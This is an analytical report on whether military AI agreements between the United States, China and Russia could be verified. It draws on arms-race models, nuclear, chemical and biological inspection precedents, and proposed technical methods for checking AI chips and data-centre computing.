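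As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements about behaviour, because states can observe its effects. They accept that states would detect violations only after the damage is done. With AI, the effects also often look the same whether or not someone broke the rule. A missile that destroys a satellite visibly breaks a ban on such attacks, but when a missile hits a school, outsiders cannot tell from the strike whether an officer or a program chose the target, as the dispute over Minab shows.

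### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Arguments for openness often assume that a state takes fewer risks when it knows how far its rival has got. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe conditions in which it takes more. Their subject is a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, rather than the adoption of drones or command software. The model assumes that:

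- Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score always wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

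A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, shortcuts matter more (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Two secret programmes resemble the middle row, and full openness resembles the bottom row. In the bitter race, openness raises the risk from 33% to 42%, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. In the milder race, openness lowers the risk from 78% to 67%, so even in this model secrecy is not always safer. The safest row does not apply to governments that already know their own programmes.

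In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop the earlier assumption that the highest score always wins. They let luck play a part, so a better performer is only more likely to win. They find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are nearly decisive. Otherwise, the benefit of discovering a wide gap, which lets both sides relax, outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one. Uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American atomic bomb project, which they use as their historical example. Einstein later wrote that he would not have helped start the project if he had known the Germans would fail.

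Another weakness of Armstrong and colleagues' model is that teams choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time and share a growing risk once their technology gets ahead of safety work. If each firm can hide its latest progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rivals that would each stop if the other did. When they cannot reliably see whether the other has stopped, each waits for the other to stop first.

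The enmity assumption is also strong. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead treats losing the race and suffering a disaster as separate harms, which is more realistic for governments that would survive coming second.

The argument for secrecy is therefore weak as a general case against inspecting military AI. It applies only to a race with a single finish line and a nearly decisive lead, but most of the programmes described here involve many tools that armed forces keep replacing. Inspectors could also report whether a state had kept to a limit without revealing how advanced its models were. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements require.

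### What the three states have agreed to

The three states' commitments on military AI are few and mostly general, and none provides for outside checks.

| Commitment or forum | United States | China | Russia | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join | Did not join | None |
| Statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Not involved | None |
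| Summit declaration on responsible military AI, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Not involved | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Announced it | Endorsed human control in general terms | Not involved | None announced |

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither offered to let the other inspect its command systems, which are among the last things a nuclear power would open to a rival.

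The pledge may be fairly reliable anyway. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a deal needs little monitoring when cheating is not very tempting. Neither leader has an obvious reason to hand the decision to a machine, and doing so would weaken his own authority. For the same reason, the pledge is weak evidence that the two countries could agree on anything they would rather not do. It also does not rule out AI in early warning systems or in the advice a president receives.

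In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on "risks and benefits". According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), China's foreign ministry also said that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

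A channel like this could stop an accident from becoming a crisis. If an American drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, Washington could quickly say that it had not ordered an attack, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe that. The published wording does not define an incident or require either side to hand over records.

The agreement reported from Shenzhen two months later is vaguer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The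 AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader principle than a rule about military decisions.

Bessent's words leave the scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) includes his further statement that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If the rule covers every military decision, it could conflict with Directive 3000.09, which lets an approved weapon choose its own targets after activation. If it covers only major actions, it may change nothing, since PLA doctrine and American policy already leave those to commanders. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) states.

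### Summits, votes and weapons talks

Support among the major powers for the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits has fallen. The United States and China both backed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The organisers did not invite Russia. In Seoul in 2024, the United States supported a more detailed document, but China declined to endorse it. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of 20 principles, and the United States and China did not. The principles included testing, clear chains of command and human responsibility for weapons, but the declaration left each government to apply them.

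The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. Delegates also blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies. Since the declaration was voluntary and involved no inspectors, fear of inspection can't explain why the two largest military powers refused to sign it.

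Votes at the United Nations show a similar American shift. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for it, China abstained and Russia voted against. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a further resolution, but the United States joined Russia in opposing it, and China abstained. These resolutions express concern and call for reports or consultations. They do not limit any weapon, so inspectors would have no limits to verify.

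Each state gives different reasons for its position. Russia argues that existing law is enough and that any talks belong in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. China says it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its narrow definition would limit what the ban covered. The Trump administration objects to international control in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

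In 2023 the convention's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's draft text relied on measures that each state would carry out itself, such as legal reviews, testing and training. The members decide by consensus, so any of the three states can block an agreement. A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, and under the draft's approach, those states would check their own compliance.

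This record fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since the states have agreed only to measures that need no inspectors. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because no government has proposed a detailed plan for inspecting military AI and had a rival reject it on security grounds, and the three states' public objections are mostly about definitions, forums and sovereignty. They may not want any limits, even ones that could be verified well.

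Nuclear arms control offers better evidence of how Russia and China regard inspectors. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the New START treaty in February 2023, he called it absurd to let Americans inspect nuclear sites while the West was helping Ukraine to strike Russian bomber bases. China has long resisted publishing the size of its nuclear arsenal, arguing that a smaller force depends more on secrecy. Both arguments are self-serving, but they describe the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model, which is that an attacker could use inspectors' findings to choose targets.

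## How inspectors have worked at secret nuclear and chemical sites

From 1988 until the pandemic, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors regularly visited each other's missile bases under rules that kept warhead designs secret. Chemical weapons inspectors have similar rules for military sites. These arrangements work best when inspectors can count physical objects at places the host has declared. This approach partly suits large AI data centres, but not the software that armed forces run in them.

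### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for a challenge inspection anywhere on the suspect's territory, including a military base. The host can't refuse, but under "managed access" it can limit what the inspectors see. The treaty text, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets these deadlines for a site the host has not declared:

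| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country |
| The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| The host accepts the boundary its accuser drew, or proposes a wider one | 24 hours after they arrive |
| The host brings the inspectors to the boundary | 36 hours after they arrive |
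| The host lets them inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| The inspectors finish | After 84 hours of inspection, unless the host agrees to more |

Inside the boundary, the host and the inspectors negotiate over access to each building. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the host may:

- remove papers and cover equipment, including computers
- log off computers and switch off instrument displays
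- limit the analysis of samples to whether a banned chemical, or a substance it breaks down into, is present
- have the inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift one corner of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not cite national security to conceal a violation. Inspectors who are still unsatisfied can't force their way in, but their report must assess how fully the host cooperated.

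These rules work much better for chemicals than for software. The host can have five days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry. Traces of nerve agent can survive a hurried clean-up, but an engineer could delete a model in minutes. Inspectors can search departing vehicles but not departing staff, who could carry a model out on a drive. The host may also cover and switch off its computers, which inspectors at an AI site would be there to examine.

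As of July 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none appears to have done so since. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention without asking for one. A state that requests an inspection risks exposing its intelligence sources and being embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. Under the convention, the OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation themselves (OPCW 2025).

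Members have instead asked for special missions, above all in Syria. Syria declared a chemical arsenal in 2013, but inspectors doubted for years that the declaration was complete. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026, with the support of the new Syrian authorities, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions. Their suspicions were right, but they needed a change of government to prove it, and it helped that old bombs stay where they are left.

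### What the United States keeps from nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. The United States, as a recognised nuclear power, does not have to accept these inspections but has volunteered for some. Its additional protocol, an agreement in force since 2009, gives the IAEA extra information and access. The protocol excludes anything that would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related places and information. The United States decides what the exclusion covers, and may also use managed access at the sites it opens.

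The exclusion protects far more than managed access does. A chemical weapons inspector can ask about a covered object and the host has to offer some answer, but the IAEA has no right to ask about a site the United States has excluded from its protocol. An AI treaty with the same clause could leave out every classified network. China and Russia also have additional protocols, but these are narrower and mostly concern nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

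Countries without nuclear weapons can also keep some nuclear material out of normal inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to build nuclear explosives but allows some other military uses of nuclear material. Under paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement, a country may withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine. It must first make an arrangement with the IAEA, promise not to use the uranium in a weapon, and report the total amount and its composition. The IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to learn its secrets. Australia and Brazil have been negotiating what would be the first such arrangements. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, a state could declare its chips, transfer them to a permitted military use and then report only how many it had moved.

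### Counting warheads under New START

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, gave inspectors access to some of the most secret places in the United States and Russia. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

An earlier treaty, START, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so counting launchers gave only an upper limit on the number of warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that New START inspectors counted the actual warheads. At a missile base, the host said how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The crew opened its front end and put a soft cover over the contents, so the inspectors could count the objects underneath without seeing their design. If the host said an object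 was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. Bombers were simpler, because each counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

Random checks worked because the inspectors already had a full list to compare with what they saw. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber its own identifier, and notified each other of changes. They could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. The negotiators listed the inspectors' equipment, down to "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. By the State Department's count, the two sides carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

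Even a small number of checks can deter cheating. Suppose a country lied about 10% of its missiles, and each of the ten yearly base inspections checked one missile at random. The chance of catching at least one lie would be about 65% in a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about 96% over three years. This assumes that the country can't correct a missile's load between learning of the inspection and opening the missile.

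New START's inspections ended for political reasons. Both sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, but Putin's suspension of the treaty in 2023 kept them from resuming and stopped Russia's data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States then withheld its own data. American officials later judged that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they relied on national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, and their judgement was noticeably less certain than a count at a base would have been. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares past agreements for their lessons on AI, warns that two-country treaties avoid the gridlock of larger ones but can break down after events such as the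 invasion of Ukraine.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) quotes Trump calling that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This shared aim doesn't limit any weapons or open any sites to inspection.

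The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that the United States, Russia and China will inspect each other's sites in the near future. It suggests an agreement that states could monitor with satellites and other remote sensors. That could work for missile silos and bombers, which are recognizable by their appearance.

### Devices that answer only yes or no

New START inspectors never had to prove that the objects under the cover were real warheads. A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would need a way to do that. A detailed radiation measurement could identify a warhead but would also reveal its design. An information barrier is a device meant to solve this problem. It measures a secret object, analyses the result internally and shows only a yes or no, usually as a green or red light. The host has to trust that the device reveals nothing more,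 and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged it.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that material removed from weapons programmes was not returned to them, even if the material's shape was still secret. Their design checked whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. In 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials a related system at Los Alamos, using a real weapon component. The technology worked well enough for a demonstration, and officials drafted a model agreement. But both countries soon had new presidents with little interest in the project, and neither government put an agreement into force.

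Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norwegians played a nuclear power dismantling a mock weapon, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and British staff played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors could follow sealed containers through the dismantling process, but they could not confirm from the seals that the first container had held a genuine weapon. The two countries also jointly built an information barrier, so that both would know what was in it. The project remained research because no treaty required Britain to let anyone check its warheads.

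Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way in 2014 to avoid recording the secret at all. Suppose a beam of neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 700 to another. The host secretly preloads the detectors with 700 and 300 counts, so both read 1,000 after the test:

preloaded counts + counts from the warhead = 1,000

The inspector sees the same number on both detectors and learns nothing about the design. If the host has substituted a fake that adds 450 counts to the first detector, that detector reads 1,150 instead of about 1,000. Random variation would account for only about 32 counts (√1,000), so the inspector can detect the fake.

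A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the disputed object and which on a reference warhead, perhaps one the inspector picked from a missile in service. A set rigged for the fake has a one-in-two chance of being used on the real warhead instead, so five rounds would expose the cheating about 97% of the time.

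The 2014 paper tested this "zero-knowledge" method in computer simulations. Two years later, researchers showed that it worked on small steel and aluminium cubes in a laboratory. No one is publicly known to have tried it on a real warhead, and it depends on the reference warhead being genuine. Like the earlier devices, it hasn't become routine, mainly because no treaty in force needs it.

An information barrier also needs a question with an agreed answer. Physical measurement can settle whether a box contains weapons-grade plutonium, but not whether a general-purpose language model is "for" choosing targets. A limit on the computing used in a training run would be easier to turn into a yes-or-no test, and some proposals for AI chips attempt this.

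### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says states have "notoriously violated" it. The worst known case was the Soviet Union's large secret programme. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations.

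The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheating, and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk", chiefly in defensive research and the drug industry. American officials also worried that it would weaken export controls. Many American allies thought an imperfect system was better than none, but the talks collapsed that year and no verification system has followed.

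The American objections amount to a claim that inspections would reveal too little about cheating and too much about everything else, which is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. The claim was partly self-serving, since that September The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects that inspectors might have wanted to ask about. But cheating is also hard to detect, because a fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, a small laboratory can do dangerous work, and staff can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. Inspectors of military AI software would face the same three problems.

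### How well the methods would transfer to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification. Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, finds no known major failure by the strongest inspection systems for nuclear material, missiles and nuclear tests. That record is encouraging, but few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under those systems, so they have not been severely tested. Weaker versions have failed, as in Iraq, which before 1991 ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting.

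Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. This conclusion covers only training large models on thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on someone developing ways to check the chips without exposing their users' secrets. The table shows how far the conditions that helped nuclear and chemical inspectors hold for large computing sites and, separately, for military software.

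| Condition | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Large AI computing sites | Military AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Missiles, munitions, kilograms of material | Chips, in very large numbers | Copies cost almost nothing |
| Declared sites | Hosts list them; spies and satellites look for others | Possible, since most are hard to hide | Can run on a drone or one server |
| Distinctive physical signs | Radiation, residues, shock waves from tests | Heat and power use, which show size | None that shows its purpose |

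Inspectors could count chips, but the 100 MW data centre in the earlier example would hold about 34,000 of them, more than 40 times the number of launchers and bombers New START allowed each country, so they would have to check samples. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting the largest users would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear material. Counting would not help inspectors verify software. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) notes that inspectors could count missiles under past treaties, but would find it hard to confirm which AI model a weapon uses, because its owner can easily change the software.

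States might also agree to declare their large data centres. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, information that was at least as sensitive. Undeclared sites would be the harder problem, as they were for the IAEA. Baker examined four countries where the agency had investigated what proved to be secret nuclear facilities, and in three of them it had acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. Those agencies have a fair chance of noticing a secret reactor, but much less chance of noticing a few servers in a military laboratory.

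AI computing differs most from nuclear work in its lack of physical signs. Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles, and IAEA samples found them at three suspected sites in Iran, which struggled to explain them. At an AI data centre, inspectors would find "no physical traces" separating permitted from prohibited computing, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that experts can check a nuclear measurement against an objective standard, but have no method of examining a neural network that they would all accept as conclusive. Baker lists the same difference and relies on future chip technology to make up for it. This is a weak point in the argument, because Ansari reviewed 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) and found that the ones treaties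 most need are also the least developed.

Other critics reject the nuclear comparison more broadly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and lists the usual objections, which are that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop much of it, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful when it shows that a nuclear method would fail for AI. This is a reasonable argument for studying the precedents, but it doesn't make AI inspections more feasible.

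Another problem with Baker's method is that it takes the obstacles one at a time and finds a nuclear system that overcame each. Inspectors came close to secret warheads under New START, but they had only a few hundred large objects to check. IAEA inspectors account for huge quantities of material, but mostly at civilian plants. Inspectors at a classified AI data centre would face the secrecy of a missile base while doing accounting on the scale of a nuclear industry, and no past system has managed both in one place.

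Baker gives stronger historical evidence of how inspection systems grow. The first IAEA inspections covered only research reactors and later spread to all declared nuclear sites. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites before they accepted inspectors, and opened medium-range missile bases to inspection before long-range ones. Governments could start the same way, by counting chips at commercial data centres, which hold fewer military secrets. It might take a shock to extend the checks to classified sites. Most states agreed to give the IAEA more power to look for secret facilities only after they learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb.

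## Technical methods for verifying AI computing

Inspectors could estimate a data centre's computing capacity by counting its chips, but they would need other methods to check what the chips were used for. Researchers have proposed several that would not give the host's models and data to a rival. With a few years of serious effort, inspectors could probably use these methods to check compliance with a rule on very large AI projects at declared sites. The methods would reveal almost nothing about military sites that a treaty allowed a state to keep closed, where a great deal of military AI could run.

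### Four questions for inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that Mauricio Baker led at the think tank RAND, divides the task into four questions:

- Did the host do the computing it declared?
- Did that computing follow the agreed rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other work?
- Does the host have data centres that it has not declared?

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that check. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, cover a wider range of agreements and assume that armed forces will use AI for secret work. They judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible.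 For rules on AI in weapons, they expected the same effort to achieve only "limited" results.

| Method | What it checks | What the host reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Hidden chips and data centres | Number, owners and locations of chips | Inspections possible now; older chips hard to trace |
| Training records | Whether a declared run happened as described | Code, data and saved weights, to trusted computers | Research; fake records still a problem |
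| Network monitoring | Undeclared work at a known site | Fingerprints of traffic, and some of the data later | Designs |
| Power sensors | Undeclared work at a known site | Electrical readings and samples of permitted work | Laboratory tests |
| Signed chip reports | What each chip ran | A signed log | Basic features on sale, but not secure enough |
| Neutral cluster | Whether records are true and the work was allowed | Full records, which only the sealed computers read | Proposal |

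### Registering and counting chips

A chip registry is mainly meant to expose hidden data centres. Inspectors would watch the factories that make AI chips, give each chip an identity that is hard to fake, and record its every owner and location until it is destroyed. They would then visit a random sample of chips to check the records.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes stricter oversight for AI chips that come with a separate security processor. Inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and examine their insides. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A single tampered device would escape inspection 999 times out of 1,000, and one may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system.

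Basic inspections need no new technology, and Ansari classes them as usable now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Chips sold before the registry existed are harder to trace. Smugglers can also move chips secretly, and a secret factory would never register its output.

Armed forces would have to reveal where their chips are. Harack and colleagues expect them to resist, because a rival could use the locations to plan an attack.

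### Records that inspectors can re-run

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in a long series of small steps. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using records of this process as evidence of how a model was trained. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. The proposal also calls for monitoring the chip supply chain, so that nobody could avoid the snapshots by collecting untracked chips.

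To test a record, trusted computers would repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training from one saved point and check whether the result was close to the next saved point. This takes much less computing than repeating the whole run. Inspectors could also check a model's answers by giving it the same prompts again, but the host would have to store those prompts, which on a military network might contain the coordinates of targets.

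When inspectors re-run a sample of recorded work, the results may match the record only approximately, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. A host might also invent a record of work it never did that passes the test, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting such fakes as an open problem. Re-running a sample therefore gives inspectors statistical confidence rather than a mathematical guarantee, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out.

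### Monitoring network links and power

Chips that work together exchange data constantly. A tap on the links between them could record a random sample of this traffic, and inspectors' computers could compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should produce. Engineers would have to redesign hardware around the chips to tap every link, because some links are proprietary or come in the same package as the chip.

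It would be easier to monitor the links between the data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for this, though they have not built it. It would work in four steps:

1. The device removes details in which someone could hide a message, such as the exact timing of data packets.
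2. It computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data says.
3. The inspector receives the hashes, and the host stores the original traffic.
4. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.

Each side can watch the device's output through optical splitters, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. If the host had falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record about 96% of the time. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The host would also have to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required.

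The device would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the data centre unnoticed, but it would not prevent the work itself. It would protect better against the removal of a secretly trained model, which can take up many gigabytes, than against the removal of a list of target coordinates, which would fit in a short message.

Measuring electricity use is another way to check what a chip is doing, and it doesn't require access to the host's data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector learned to recognize permitted work, either a model answering prompts or an idle chip, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five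 ways. In a separate test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted jobs, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are strong, but the test was very small. The model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test a host that adapts its disguises to the detector. The single false alarm is too little data for a reliable estimate, but at the observed rate a data centre with 34,000 chips would produce nearly 3,900 false alarms an hour.

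The detector also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Other detectors are trained on examples of forbidden work and can fail on disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson cites two 2026 studies in which detection rates for some unfamiliar disguises fell, to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other. An extra test in the second study restored detection to at least 98%.

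Kimpson's experiment tested whether power readings could distinguish training from the use of a finished model, but not whether they could distinguish a model that ranks targets from one that plans deliveries. The second distinction would matter more for most military sites. Cost is another obstacle, because a sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

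### Chips that report what they ran

The chip itself could produce the most exact record of its work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would log the model, code and data the chip used, and the chip would sign the log with a secret key so that inspectors could detect later changes. A related feature, confidential computing, protects data while the chip is using it, which could let an inspector test a host's model and learn only the result.

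Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot safety test with Anthropic. But existing versions are probably not secure enough for use between rival governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in related Intel and AMD technology. Washington would also have to trust reports from Huawei chips, and Beijing those from Nvidia chips. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws once they have made a chip, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

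Some proposals go further and would make chips block work that breaks a rule. Harack and colleagues doubt that armed forces would accept equipment that could shut itself down. The US government does not want even American suppliers to have that power, so it probably would not give it to a rival.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let an inspector confirm that a computation followed a rule without seeing the data or having to trust the chip. Producing such a proof takes so much computing that Harack and colleagues considered the method impractical at scale, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* still treats the computing required as a central problem.

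### A sealed cluster on neutral ground

To re-run a sample of a country's AI computing work, inspectors need computers that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose that the two governments build a data centre together, preferably in a neutral country. Both would inspect the hardware, guard the site and control everything that entered or left. The inspected country would send its records in encrypted form, and hashes from earlier monitoring would prove that these were the originals. The data centre would repeat part of the work, run the inspectors' tests and release only a short answer, much like the information barriers designed for nuclear warhead inspections.

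No such cluster is known to exist. Some of the security problems have no publicly known solution, and joint control would make them harder to solve. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a small number of key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a wider system would take one to three years of intense work. Those estimates assume strong political support, which the three governments have not shown.

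Human inspectors could judge cases that automated tests can't, but they would remember what they saw. In the most extreme version of the plan, they would live and work in isolation for years afterwards. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations.

A commercial developer might agree to use a neutral cluster if the encryption were good enough. An army would probably be more reluctant, because it would have to send its targeting model, and perhaps its officers' prompts, to a building that its rival helped to guard.

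### A random sample and an exempt site

Suppose that 1% of a country's AI chips are breaking a rule, and inspectors check 300 chips at random. If each check always recognises a breach, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The result is nearly the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million, so checking a few hundred could be quite effective. But if all the offending chips are in a military site that the treaty exempts, inspectors have no chance of finding a breach, however many chips they check, because they can only sample chips elsewhere.

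| Share of offending chips inside the exempt site | Chance of detection, 300 checks | Chance of detection, 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Half | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 26% | 95% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

Extra checks help if a state leaves some of the offending chips outside the exempt site, but a state that knows where the boundary is has no reason to do so. A clean result could do harm by persuading other governments that the whole country was complying. Such an exemption is plausible, since the American protocol with the IAEA contains a similar one.

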